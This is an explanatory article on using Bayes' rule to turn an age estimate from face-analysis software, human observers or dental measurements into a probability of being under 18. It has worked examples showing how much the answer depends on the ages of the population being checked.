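# From an age estimate to the probability of being under 18: a Bayesian calculation

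## What does an age estimate tell us, and what do we want to know?

Age estimation means judging how old someone is from their body or appearance, usually because no trustworthy document shows their age. A dentist can do it from an X-ray of the wisdom teeth, a shop assistant by looking at the customer, and a computer program from a photograph of a face. The result is often a single number, such as 19. But the shop, website or immigration office that asked for the estimate may only need to know whether the person is under 18. An estimate of 19 isn't enough to tell, because it could easily be a few years too high or too low.

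Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns an age estimate into a probability that the person is under 18. The calculation requires knowing how far the estimates tend to be from people's true ages and the mix of ages among the people who undergo the check. The mix of ages is easy to leave out, but it can change the probability a great deal.

### True age, estimate and apparent age

A person's true age, A, is the time since their birth. The estimate, E, is the age that a program or observer reports. According to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, face-analysis software converts a picture of a face into a numerical representation, and a model trained on faces of known ages converts that into an age or an age range. POST says that no method establishes an exact age. For medical methods, this is because people develop at different rates, so two people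 born on the same day can have quite different teeth and bones (*A probability model for estimating age in young individuals*).

Apparent age is a third quantity, the average age that people guess from someone's appearance. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses 7,591 photographs, each with a true age and an apparent age, which is the mean of about 38 human guesses. Neural networks trained to predict how much the guesses varied predicted a standard deviation (a measure of spread, explained below) of about 4.2 years. Asking more people would make the apparent age more precise, but it would not close the gap between apparent and true age, because some people look younger or older than they are.

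The distinction between true and apparent age affects which error figures are useful. A program can be trained to predict either one, and *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) notes that developers often choose apparent age because human annotators can easily supply the labels. Such a program can still yield a probability of being under 18, provided somebody has compared its output with true ages. The best model of Foitos and colleagues had an average error of 8.0 years, but it was trained to predict apparent age, so that figure doesn't help determine who is a minor (a person whose true age is under 18).

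The calculation also requires a person with a true age. People without a birth certificate still have a true age, because they have a date of birth even if nobody can document it. Observers may agree that a cartoon character or a computer-generated face looks 19, but that is only an apparent age. The character or face has no date of birth, so "the probability that A is below 18" has no meaning for it. For a photograph of a real person, the relevant true age is the person's age on the day the photograph was taken.

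### How far off is an estimate?

The error of an estimate is E − A, in years, so an error of +2 means the estimate is two years too high. Two summaries of the error are common, and they are easy to mix up.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between estimated and true age, ignoring the sign. Suppose five people have errors of −4, −1, 0, +2 and +3 years. The distances add up to 10, so the MAE is 2 years. The standard deviation measures how widely the signed errors scatter around their average, which is zero here. The squared errors are 16, 1, 0, 4 and 9. Their mean is 6, so the standard deviation is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 years. It is larger than the MAE here because squaring gives large errors extra weight. But if every estimate were exactly 3 years too high, the MAE would be 3 years and the standard deviation would be zero, because the errors would all be the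 same.

An MAE is an average, so it doesn't limit how large an individual error can be. POST quotes a 2026 study in which a UK government department warned that even with an average error of one to two years, a 16-year-old could pass for 18.

To say how often an error of a given size occurs, one needs the shape of the distribution as well. The usual first assumption is a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, centred on the true age. About 68% of errors then lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. With a standard deviation of 3 years, which is the constructed value in all the examples from here on, about 68% of people aged exactly 16 get an estimate between 13 and 19. For a normal error centred on zero, the two summaries stand in a fixed ratio:

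MAE = √(2/π) × standard deviation ≈ 0.80 × standard deviation

The factor comes from averaging the distance from zero over the whole bell curve. A standard deviation of 3 years therefore corresponds to an MAE of about 2.4 years, and multiplying an MAE by 1.25 gives the standard deviation. The conversion fails if the program overestimates or underestimates ages on average, or if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve.

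*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of age-estimation programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The column headed "SD" in its tables gives the spread of the *absolute* errors around their mean, the MAE. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 3 years, that spread is only about 1.8 years. Anyone who used the column as the standard deviation of the error in a Bayesian calculation would be assuming a much more accurate program than the one NIST tested.

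### Two questions that sound alike

How often a 17-year-old gets an estimate of 19 is a different question from how often a person with an estimate of 19 is 17. We could answer the first by looking at the estimates for a group of 17-year-olds, and the second by checking the birth certificates of everybody with an estimate of 19. We write the first as P(E = 19 | A = 17) and the second as P(A = 17 | E = 19), where E is the estimate, A is the actual age, and the vertical bar means "given".

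The first question is about the estimator alone. In the constructed example, about 11% of people aged exactly 17 get an estimate that rounds to 19, whatever group they are in. To answer the second question, we also need to know the ages of the people in the group. With the same estimator and the same error, everyone with an estimate of 19 is 17 in a school class where all the pupils are 17, and no one with that estimate is 17 at a reunion of people in their thirties.

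Swapping the two conditional probabilities is a common mistake called the confusion of the inverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example in which senior citizens account for more than half of a year's deaths. It clearly doesn't follow that more than half of all senior citizens died that year. The mistake is harder to notice when the estimate and the quantity we want to know are both ages.

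Published error rates for age estimation answer the first question. NIST publishes a report card for each program that a developer submits. On the card for a program from the Irish company Daon, updated in April 2026, FPR(x, y) is the proportion of x-year-olds whose estimated age is at least y. When x is below y, this is a false positive rate, where "positive" means that the person passes as old enough. FNR(x, y) is the proportion of x-year-olds whose estimated age is below y. Both are shares of a group of people with the same true age. So a false positive rate of 5% for 17-year-olds at some pass mark means that 5 in 100 of the 17-year-olds pass. It does not give the proportion of 17-year-olds, or of minors, among the people who pass.

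Hanaoka and colleagues define a measure called "ineffectiveness", which averages the false positive rates at ages below the legal limit. It weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to try to get past the check. The second question also requires population shares, but for adults as well as minors. Ineffectiveness leaves adults out, so it measures only how often minors get through.

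The two questions also have different answers in real data. Kimmerle and Konigsberg (2011), in *Assumptions and Bias in Recalibrating Age Standards Across Populations*, re-analysed published data on age estimation from teeth, including one set on the wisdom teeth of 950 people aged 12 to 22. They found that the probability of being over 18 differed substantially from the accuracy the published studies had reported.

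### A count of 1,000 people

We can get from one question to the other by counting people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000, 800 people are exactly 16 and 200 are exactly 20. A program estimates everyone's age, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 years. We are interested in the people whose estimated age is 18 or over.

A 16-year-old will be estimated to be 18 or older only if the error is at least +2 years, which is two thirds of a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal curve, the probability of this is about 25%. A 20-year-old will be estimated to be 18 or older unless the estimate is more than 2 years too low, so by symmetry the probability is about 75%.

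| True age (constructed) | People | Estimate 18 or over | Estimate under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 16 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Exactly 20 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |

Of the 350 people with an estimate of 18 or over, 200 (57%) are minors. The program passes most of the adults and stops most of the minors, but most of the people it passes are still minors because minors outnumbered adults four to one.

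If the numbers are reversed, so that 200 people are 16 and 800 are 20, the same program gives 50 minors and 600 adults an estimate of 18 or over. Minors then make up 50 of those 650 people, or 8%.

In this count, the prior is the distribution of true ages before anyone sees an estimate, which in the first group is 80% aged 16 and 20% aged 20. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result at each possible true age, here 25% at 16 and 75% at 20. (These add up to 100% because 16 and 20 are equally far from 18. Likelihoods at different ages need not do so in general.) The posterior is the distribution of true ages given the result, here 57% aged 16 and 43% aged 20. The probability of being a minor is the part of the posterior below 18, which is 57%.

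In a group of 500 minors and 500 adults aged 20, 125 of the 500 people with an estimate of 18 or over are minors. That share, 25%, happens to equal the false positive rate, so someone who confused the two questions would still get the right answer. If the adults were 22, about 91% of them would pass, and the share of minors among those who passed would drop to about 22%, while the false positive rate stayed at 25%.

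### Bayes' rule

The table contains the whole of the rule. The number of people who have a given age *and* a given estimate is the number of that age multiplied by the share of them who get the estimate. Dividing by everybody who got the estimate, whatever their age, gives the posterior. For an age a and an estimate e:

P(A = a | E = e) = P(E = e | A = a) × P(A = a) / Σ P(E = e | A = x) × P(A = x)

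The sum in the denominator runs over every possible age x. Adding up the left-hand side over all ages below 18 gives the probability that the person is a minor. The rule also works if the evidence is a range, such as "18 or over". Kimmerle and Konigsberg write it with a stage of tooth development in place of the estimate.

With only two possibilities, minor or adult, the arithmetic is quicker in odds. The odds of being a minor are the probability of being one divided by the probability of not being one, and Bayes' rule becomes:

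posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result for a minor divided by its probability for an adult, here 25% / 75%, or one third. In the first group, the prior odds are 800 to 200, or 4. Multiplying by one third gives posterior odds of 4/3, which is a probability of 4/7, or 57%. In the second group, the prior odds are 1/4, the posterior odds are 1/12, and the probability is 1/13, or 8%. The estimate divides the odds by three in both groups, so the difference between 57% and 8% comes entirely from the prior odds.

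*Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* argues that it is not meaningful to speak of the probability of being above or below an age limit without a prior age distribution, though it acknowledges that requiring one may seem counter-intuitive when the people's ages are unknown. Leaving the prior out of the formula is the same as assuming equal numbers at every age, because P(A = x) cancels from the top and bottom when it is the same at every age. Kimmerle and Konigsberg offer this uniform prior for researchers who do not want an informative one. It is still an assumption about who is being checked, and it would be badly wrong for the 800 and 200.

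The likelihood must also match what the observer knows. "18 or over" lumps an estimate of 19 together with estimates of 24 or 27, which 20-year-olds get far more often than 16-year-olds do. If the program reports 19.0, the estimate is 3 years too high for a 16-year-old and 1 year too low for a 20-year-old. At 19.0, the bell curve for 16-year-olds is about 0.64 times as high as the one for 20-year-olds, which is much weaker evidence of adulthood than the ratio of one third for "18 or over". The probability of being a minor becomes 72% in the first constructed group and 14% in the second, compared with 57% and 8% for someone who knows only that the estimate was 18 or over.

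## How is the probability of being under 18 computed from an estimate of 19?

Real groups contain more ages than 16 and 20, but the method is still a count, with more rows. The prior is a constructed *even population*, with equal numbers of people at every age from 13 up to 30. Five of those 17 years are below 18, so 29% of the people are minors. The likelihood comes from the same constructed normal error as before, with a standard deviation of 3 years. This is a forward error model, meaning that it describes the estimate given the true age. It assumes that the program is right on average at every age and that its errors are as large at 14 as at 28, which may not hold for a real program.

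Adding up Bayes' rule over all ages below 18 gives

P(A < 18 | E = 19) = Σ(x < 18) P(E = 19 | A = x) × P(A = x) / Σ(all x) P(E = 19 | A = x) × P(A = x)

The probability of being under 18 is the sum of prior times likelihood over ages below 18, divided by the same sum over every age in the population.

### The sum on a yearly grid

Age is continuous, so x can take infinitely many values. The easiest way to handle this is to divide ages 13 to 30 into 17 one-year slices and treat everyone in a slice as if they were its middle age (13.5, 14.5 and so on). *Bayesian Updating with Continuous Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of notes for a statistics course at MIT, does the same for a bent coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, first with four slices and then with eight.

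Suppose there are 17,000 people, 1,000 in each slice, and the program reports ages to one decimal place. It reports 19.0 when its unrounded estimate falls between 18.95 and 19.05. The probability of that is roughly the width of the window, 0.1 years, times the height of the bell curve:

P(E = 19.0 | A = x) ≈ 0.1 × 1 / (3√(2π)) × exp(−(19 − x)² / 18)

The 18 in the exponent is twice the square of the standard deviation and is unrelated to the legal age. For someone aged 17.5, the distance from 19 is 1.5 years, which squared is 2.25, and exp(−2.25 / 18) is 0.88. Multiplying this by the constant in front, 0.0133, gives a likelihood of 0.0117, or 1.17%. About 11.7 of the 1,000 people aged 17 should therefore get an estimate of 19.0.

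| Age at last birthday (constructed) | Midpoint | People (prior) | Likelihood of 19.0 | Expected number with 19.0 (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 14 | 14.5 | 1,000 | 0.43% | 4.3 |
| 15 | 15.5 | 1,000 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 16 | 16.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 9.4 |
| 17 | 17.5 | 1,000 | 1.17% | 11.7 |
| 18 | 18.5 | 1,000 | 1.31% | 13.1 |
| 19 | 19.5 | 1,000 | 1.31% | 13.1 |
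| 20 | 20.5 | 1,000 | 1.17% | 11.7 |
| 21 | 21.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 9.4 |
| 22 | 22.5 | 1,000 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 23 | 23.5 | 1,000 | 0.43% | 4.3 |
| 24 | 24.5 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 25.5 | 1,000 | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 26 | 26.5 | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 27 | 27.5 | 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 28 | 28.5 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 29 | 29.5 | 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.1 |
| **Under 18** | | 5,000 | | 34.7 |
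| **18 and over** | | 12,000 | | 63.1 |
| **Everyone** | | 17,000 | | 97.8 |

The last three rows are sums of the unrounded figures. About 98 people get an estimate of 19.0, and about 35 of them are minors, so the probability of being under 18 is 34.7 / 97.8, or about 35%.

The likelihood column has no total because likelihoods at different ages need not add up to 100%. The tables in *Continuous Data with Continuous Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) have "no sum" in that place. Multiplying the whole column by a constant would not change the answer, since the constant would appear in both the 34.7 and the 97.8 and cancel in their ratio. The width of the window therefore doesn't matter as long as it is narrow.

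Before the estimate, the probability of being a minor was 29%. An estimate of 19 raises it to 35%, even though 19 is above the legal age, because it rules out far fewer of the minors than of the adults. People in their late twenties make up a good part of the adults in this population, and most of them would get a much higher estimate.

Sironi, Gallidabino and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic graphical models to deal with age estimation of living persons*, recommend describing the result by the posterior odds, in their case the odds of being over 18, and take odds above one to mean that the evidence corroborates adulthood. In the even population, the prior odds of adulthood were 12 to 5, or 2.4 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 1.8 to 1. Adulthood is still the more probable answer, but the evidence has made it less probable than it was. To tell whether the evidence supports adulthood,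 one has to compare the posterior odds with the prior odds.

### How well does 19 separate 17 from 20?

An estimate of 19 is one year from 20 and two years from 17. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

P(E = 19 | A = 17) / P(E = 19 | A = 20) = exp(−(2² − 1²) / 18) = exp(−1/6) ≈ 0.85

People aged exactly 17 get an estimate of 19 about 85% as often as people aged exactly 20. In a group made up only of these two ages in equal numbers, a person with an estimate of 19 would have a 46% probability of being 17 and a 54% probability of being 20. The same estimate doesn't help distinguish 17 from 21, because both are two years away from it.

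This ratio is so weak because the error is large. With a standard deviation of 1 year instead of 3, the 18 in the exponent would become 2 and the ratio would fall to about 0.22. The probability of being under 18 in the even population would then be about 16%. Even with the larger error, an estimate of 19 is informative about ages further away, since it is only about 1% as likely for someone exactly 28 as for someone exactly 19.

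A range around the estimate doesn't establish whether the person is under 18 either. Two standard deviations on each side of 19 gives a range from 13 to 25, with 18 well inside it. Sironi and colleagues give a medical example, a partly fused collarbone, for which the standard method gives an average age of 20.9 years and a 95% interval from 16.5 to 25.5. They point out that a court can't tell from an interval containing 18 which side of 18 is more likely. They instead calculate the whole posterior distribution and measure how much of it lies on each side of 18.

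### The same answer from an integral

With thinner and thinner slices, the sums become integrals. Write f(19 | a) for the height of the bell curve at an estimate of 19 when the true age is a, and g(a) for the density of the prior, meaning the share of the population per year of age:

P(A < 18 | E = 19) = ∫ from 13 to 18 of f(19 | a) g(a) da / ∫ from 13 to 30 of f(19 | a) g(a) da

In the even population g(a) is 1/17 everywhere, so it cancels. What remains is the area under a bell curve. The height f(19 | a) depends only on the distance between 19 and a, so as a function of a it is itself a bell curve, centred on 19. Tables and spreadsheets give such areas through the normal distribution function Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Age 18 is a third of a standard deviation below 19, age 13 is two standard deviations below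 it, and age 30 is 3.67 above it. Therefore

P(A < 18 | E = 19) = [Φ(−0.33) − Φ(−2)] / [Φ(3.67) − Φ(−2)] ≈ (0.369 − 0.023) / (1.000 − 0.023) ≈ 0.35

The grid and the integral give probabilities that differ by about 0.03 percentage points, so one-year slices are thin enough for an age-estimation error of this size.

Leaving out the prior gives Φ(−0.33), or 37%, which is the part of a bell curve around 19 that lies below 18. This is the same as assuming a uniform prior with no youngest or oldest age. The result is close to 35% because few people under 13 or over 30 would get an estimate of 19. The difference would be much larger if there were many more people on one side of 18 than on the other.

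The integral also works for a population made of several flat blocks. If a share w of the people is spread evenly from age l to age u, that block contributes

w / (u − l) × [Φ((u − 19) / 3) − Φ((l − 19) / 3)]

to the bottom of the fraction, and to the top as well if it lies below 18. For a constructed service with 70% of its users between 13 and 18 and the rest between 18 and 30, this gives about 75%, and for a constructed adult venue with 5% of its visitors between 13 and 18 and the rest between 18 and 40, about 11%.

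### A closed form for a normal prior

Flat blocks have sharp edges that real populations may lack. Another convenient choice is a normal prior, where true ages follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t. Let s be the standard deviation of the error and e the estimate. Leaving out constants, the product of prior and likelihood at age a is

exp(−(a − m)² / (2t²)) × exp(−(e − a)² / (2s²))

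Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum of the exponents is a quadratic in a, and completing the square turns it into

−(a − μ)² / (2v) + a constant

where

1/v = 1/s² + 1/t²

μ = (e/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The constant cancels when we divide by the total, leaving a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v (the square of the standard deviation), so the posterior is normal too. One over the variance is called the precision. The posterior precision is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the estimate, and the posterior mean is the average of the estimate and the prior mean m, each weighted by its precision. *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) works through an example in which a prior with mean 4 and variance 8 and a measurement of 3 with variance 5 give a posterior with mean 44/13, about 3.4, and variance 40/13, about 3.1.

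Now take a constructed clientele with a mean age of 30 and a standard deviation of 8 years. The precision of the estimate is 1/9 and that of the prior is 1/64, so the estimate gets 64/73 of the weight, or 88%, and the prior mean gets the other 12%. The posterior mean is

μ = (64 × 19 + 9 × 30) / 73 ≈ 20.4 years

and the posterior standard deviation is √(576/73), about 2.8 years. The probability of being under 18 is

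Φ((18 − 20.4) / 2.8) ≈ Φ(−0.84) ≈ 0.20

So an estimate of 19 gives a probability of about 20%. Before the estimate it was Φ(−1.5), or about 7%.

The posterior mean is above 19 even though the program is unbiased for people of every age. In this clientele, 22-year-olds are more common than 16-year-olds, so more of the estimates of 19 come from people three years older than 19 than from people three years younger.

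A normal prior has no lower limit, and this one puts about 1.7% of people below 13. Excluding them would still give an answer of about 20%. A wide prior centred near 18 would be a bigger problem because it would include many small children.

The grid is still better when the prior or the likelihood has a less convenient shape. In *Quantifying Facial Age by Posterior of Age Comparisons* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017), annotators judge only whether the person in a photograph looks older than someone whose age is known. The likelihood of the answer "older" is an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.36(a − k))), where a is the person's true age and k is the known age. When k = 18, the likelihood is 0.41 if a = 17 and 0.67 if a = 20. Each photograph gets six comparisons, and the posterior is a flat prior multiplied by all six likelihoods.

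Multiplying the likelihoods from the six comparisons assumes that the comparisons are independent once the true age is known. This is doubtful for faces, because someone who looks old for their age will look older in all six, which makes the posterior too narrow and shifts it towards older ages. Multiplying the likelihoods from two similar programs run on the same photograph causes the same problem.

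### What does "19" mean?

All the results so far are for an estimate of 19.0. If a program cuts off the decimals, "19" can be anything from 19.0 to 19.99, and the middle of that range is 19.5. Putting 19.5 into the formula for the even population gives

[Φ(−0.5) − Φ(−2.17)] / [Φ(3.5) − Φ(−2.17)] ≈ 0.30

If the program rounds the estimate down, the probability of being under 18 is therefore about 30% rather than 35%. A stricter calculation would use the probability that the estimate falls between 19 and 20, which is Φ((20 − a) / 3) − Φ((19 − a) / 3) at true age a. This also gives about 30%, so the shortcut is good enough. If the program rounds to the nearest whole number, "19" covers 18.5 to 19.5 and the probability remains 35%.

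Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, require programs to return fractional ages for NIST's tests, though they note that some specifications for adult age checks ask for whole numbers. They also note that people state their age rounded down, so someone aged 18 years and 11 months says 18, and a program trained on such ages may give estimates that are too low. If it learned the labels perfectly, its estimates would be half a year too low on average. An output of 19.0 would then correspond to an unbiased estimate of 19.5, and the 30% probability would apply. If the program also cut off the decimals, "19" would correspond to about 20, and the probability would be about 25%.

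True ages have the same half-year problem, because official statistics usually record age at last birthday, as in the US health statistics that CDC's *Age* (2025) describes. People listed as 17 are anywhere from 17.0 up to 18.0, and their average age is about 17.5. National Records of Scotland's *Age and age standardisation rates* corrects for this by adding half a year when averaging, so people who died at 77 count as 77 years and 6 months.

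Leaving out that correction changes the answer by as much as rounding the estimate does. If someone repeats the grid calculation with true ages of exactly 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 29, and an estimate of 19.0, everyone in the grid is half a year too young. The minors are then further from 19 than they should be, and the result is 30% instead of 35%. If the estimate has also been rounded down and the analyst treats both numbers as exact, the two mistakes nearly cancel. The calculation still gives 30%, but that is the right answer for an estimate whose decimals were dropped. It is safer to put the true ages and the estimate on the same continuous scale first.

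Some recorded ages need a larger correction. The encyclopedia entry *Age Measurement* describes an East Asian system that counts a newborn as one and adds a year at each New Year. Someone who is 19 by that count has usually completed only 17 or 18 years, so records that mix this system with age in completed years could list minors as adults.

### A medical example: wisdom teeth

Bjørk, Kvaal and colleagues (2023) carry out the same calculation on wisdom teeth (third molars) in *Age prediction in sub-adults based on MRI segmentation of 3rd molar tissue*. They scanned volunteers of known age and measured the volumes of the tissues inside each tooth. Their most useful measurement was the share of the upper wisdom teeth made up of pulp (the soft core) and predentine (new dentine that has not yet hardened). This share falls with age.

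Bjørk and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the share on age, with a separate starting level for each sex. This forward model describes the measurement given the true age, as the bell curve does in the constructed example. With a flat prior from 14.0 to 23.0 years, Bayes' rule converts the tooth measurement directly into a curve of possible ages, so no single estimated age such as 19 is needed. Bjørk and colleagues drew these curves for four hypothetical measurements in each sex and reported the area above 18. The table gives the remainder, the probability of being under 18.

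| Share of pulp and predentine, males | Probability under 18 | Share of pulp and predentine, females | Probability under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | 3% | 0.067 | 5% |
| 0.085 | 13% | 0.082 | 22% |
| 0.11 | 53% | 0.099 | 56% |
| 0.13 | 84% | 0.12 | 83% |

Four of the nine years in the prior are below 18, so the probability of being under 18 is 44% before any measurement. A share of 0.11 in a male raises it only to 53%, while the lowest and highest measurements change it much more. The percentages are the model's outputs for invented measurements, so nobody has checked that 97% of males with a share of 0.068 are adults. The model is also based on only 67 people, because the researchers excluded 32 of the 99 they enrolled, mostly because a tooth was unsuitable or the scan failed.

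Bjørk and colleagues started the prior at 14 because the third molar is not suitable for measurement below that age. The upper limit of 23 was, in their words, "a matter of choice". They note that BioAlder, a tool that combines third molars with the bones of the hand and wrist, stops at 20.5 for its dental assessment, and that a higher limit makes it more likely that a minor will be classed as an adult. *Prediction of Age Older than 18 Years in Sub-adults by MRI Segmentation*, a companion study of the first and second molars, uses the same limits so that its results are comparable.

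This choice can substantially change the result for the constructed estimate of 19.0. With the same error of 3 years and a flat prior from 14 to 20.5, the probability of being under 18 is 50%. Raising the prior's upper limit to 23 lowers the probability to 37%, because people aged 20.5 to 23 often get an estimate of 19. Raising the limit to 30 lowers the probability only to 34%, because people aged 23 to 30 rarely get that estimate.

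## How much does the answer change with the ages of the people being checked?

Besides differing in the age of their oldest members, real populations can contain mostly minors or almost none, and the minors may be mostly 13 or mostly 17. The calculations below change only the prior, keeping the constructed estimate of 19.0 and the error standard deviation of 3 years.

### The same estimate in three populations

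Two more constructed populations serve as comparisons with the even population. On a *teen-heavy service*, 70% of users are spread evenly over ages 13 up to 18 and 30% over ages 18 up to 30. At an *adult venue*, 5% of visitors are spread evenly over ages 13 up to 18 and 95% over ages 18 up to 40.

In the formula for flat blocks, each block contributes its share of people per year of age multiplied by the area under the bell curve around 19 that lies within the block. That area is 0.347 for ages 13 to 18 and 0.630 for ages 18 to 30. Extending the second block to age 40 raises its area only to 0.631.

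Teen-heavy service:

- minors: 0.70 / 5 × 0.347 = 0.0485
- adults: 0.30 / 12 × 0.630 = 0.0158
- P(A < 18 | E = 19) = 0.0485 / (0.0485 + 0.0158) ≈ 0.75

The even population has as many people per year of age below 18 as above it, so the probability is 0.347 / (0.347 + 0.630), the 35% found earlier.

Adult venue:

- minors: 0.05 / 5 × 0.347 = 0.0035
- adults: 0.95 / 22 × 0.631 = 0.0272
- P(A < 18 | E = 19) = 0.0035 / (0.0035 + 0.0272) ≈ 0.11

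The table turns these figures into counts for 10,000 people in each population, with a program that reports ages to one decimal place.

| Constructed population | Minors per year of age | Adults per year of age | Minors with 19.0 | Adults with 19.0 | Under 18 before the estimate | Under 18 given 19.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teen-heavy service | 1,400 | 250 | 48.5 | 15.8 | 70% | 75% |
| Even population | 588 | 588 | 20.4 | 37.1 | 29% | 35% |
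| Adult venue | 100 | 432 | 3.5 | 27.2 | 5% | 11% |

So a person with an estimate of 19 is probably a minor on the teen-heavy service and probably an adult at the venue, although the program and its errors are the same. A venue visitor with an estimate of 19 has an 11% probability of being a minor, and on the teen-heavy service the probability is that low only when the estimate reaches about 24.

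A more accurate program helps in all three places, but the results still differ widely. With a standard deviation of 1 year instead of 3, the probabilities for an estimate of 19.0 are about 51%, 16% and 4%. The odds of being a minor are still about 24 times as high on the teen-heavy service as at the adult venue, as they were with the larger error.

### The number of people per year of age

The factor of 24 comes from the second and third columns of the table. In each population, the posterior odds of being a minor are

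(minors per year of age / adults per year of age) × (0.347 / 0.630)

The second fraction is about 0.55 and is nearly the same in all three populations, because it depends only on the estimate, the error and the age limits. The first fraction is the density ratio, which is the number of people per year of age below 18 divided by the number per year above 18. It is 5.6 on the teen-heavy service, 1 in the even population and 0.23 at the adult venue. Multiplying by 0.55 gives odds of 3.1, 0.55 and 0.13, which correspond to the probabilities of 75%, 35% and 11%. Going from the venue to the teen-heavy service multiplies the density ratio, and therefore the odds, by 24.

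Ages near 19 affect the answer most. Someone aged exactly 13 or exactly 25 gets an estimate of 19.0 about 14% as often as someone aged exactly 19. Someone aged 30 gets that estimate about 0.1% as often, and someone aged 40 practically never gets it. In the even population, about 70% of people with an estimate of 19.0 are aged from 16 up to 22.

Suppose another 10,000 people, all over 40, join the 10,000 users of the teen-heavy service. The share of minors among all users falls from 70% to 35%. But almost none of the new users will get an estimate of 19.0, so the group with that estimate still contains 48.5 minors and 15.8 adults, and the probability is still 75%. A calculation that used the new 35% share as the prior, but left the distribution of ages within each group unchanged, would wrongly give a much lower probability.

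The sudden change in numbers at exactly 18 comes from how the populations were constructed. Where numbers change smoothly with age, there are about as many people just below 18 as just above it, so the comparison has to cover several years on each side. In the constructed clientele with a mean age of 30, people aged 22 are about 2.8 times as common as people aged 16, which is why an estimate of 19 gave only a 20% probability of being under 18. The number of years that matter depends on the error in the estimate. If its standard deviation were 1 year, 16-year-olds and 22-year-olds would both rarely get an estimate of 19.0.

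### When older people do count

People over 40 can be left out of the calculation only if they rarely get the result in question. If the program reports just "18 or over", nearly all of them get that result. On the original teen-heavy service, about 1,590 minors and 2,700 adults get it, so 37% of the people with that result are minors. After the 10,000 people over 40 join, the share drops to 11%.

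The last stage of tooth development is like "18 or over" in that a tooth that has finished growing stays that way. Tvete, Konigsberg and Liversidge (2016), in *Age distribution estimation given molar stages for males and females*, modelled the growth of second and third molars from the X-rays of more than 4,400 people. They used a flat prior from 0 to 110 years, assuming these limits were too distant to affect the results. That is reasonable for the middle stages, because half-formed teeth are very rare outside a limited range of ages. For the last stage, Tvete and colleagues say that the resulting age distribution should be disregarded, because the upper limit clearly affects it. A flat prior up to 110 includes many people with finished teeth, nearly all of them far above 18.

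In *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals*, raising the upper limit of a flat prior barely changed the probability of being under 18 when the evidence combined the bones of the hand and wrist with a wisdom tooth. The effect of the upper limit therefore depends on whether the oldest people in the prior could plausibly have produced the result. They are much less likely to produce an exact estimate of 19.0 than a finished wisdom tooth.

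### Why the share of minors is not enough

Adding the 10,000 older users changed the share of minors but not the answer. The answer can also change when the share of minors stays the same. In every row of the next table, 70% of the users are minors and 30% are adults, as on the teen-heavy service, but the ages within the two groups differ. Users are spread evenly across each age range, which runs up to but does not include the second number.

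| Minors' ages (constructed) | Adults' ages | Minors with 19.0 per 10,000 | Adults with 19.0 per 10,000 | Under 18 given 19.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 18 | 18 to 30 | 48.5 | 15.8 | 75% |
| 13 to 15 | 18 to 30 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 60% |
| 17 to 18 | 18 to 30 | 81.9 | 15.8 | 84% |
| 13 to 18 | 18 to 20 | 48.5 | 39.2 | 55% |
| 13 to 18 | 18 to 60 | 48.5 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 13 to 15 | 18 to 20 | 24.0 | 39.2 | 38% |

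If all the minors are 13 or 14, the probability falls from 75% to 60%. These minors are four to six years younger than the estimate of 19, so they get that estimate about half as often as minors spread over the whole range. The probability is still 60% because most of the users are minors and errors of four to six years aren't very rare when the standard deviation is 3. If the minors also include 15-year-olds, the probability is 67%. In the last row, the minors are far from 19 and the adults are close to it, so a person with an estimate of 19 is more likely to be an adult, even though adults make up only 30% of the users.

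The odds form of Bayes' rule seems to promise that the share of minors would be enough. It multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and in the example with only 16-year-olds and 20-year-olds, that ratio depended on the program alone. When minors and adults each have a range of ages, it becomes

average likelihood of 19.0 among the minors / average likelihood of 19.0 among the adults

and both averages depend on the prior. On the teen-heavy service, the likelihood ratio is 1.3. It is also 1.3 in the even population, because the ages within each group follow the same pattern there. At the adult venue, it is 2.4, because many of the adults are in their thirties and would hardly ever get an estimate of 19. With minors aged only 13 and 14 on the teen-heavy service, it is 0.65. The same estimate from the same program is then evidence for being a minor in one population and evidence against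 it in another.

Medicine has the same problem, called the "spectrum effect". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how it arises when a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and the test measures that scale with some error. People whose true values are close to the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified, so a test makes more mistakes in a group with many such people. Age estimation fits this description, with age as the scale and 18 as the cut-off.

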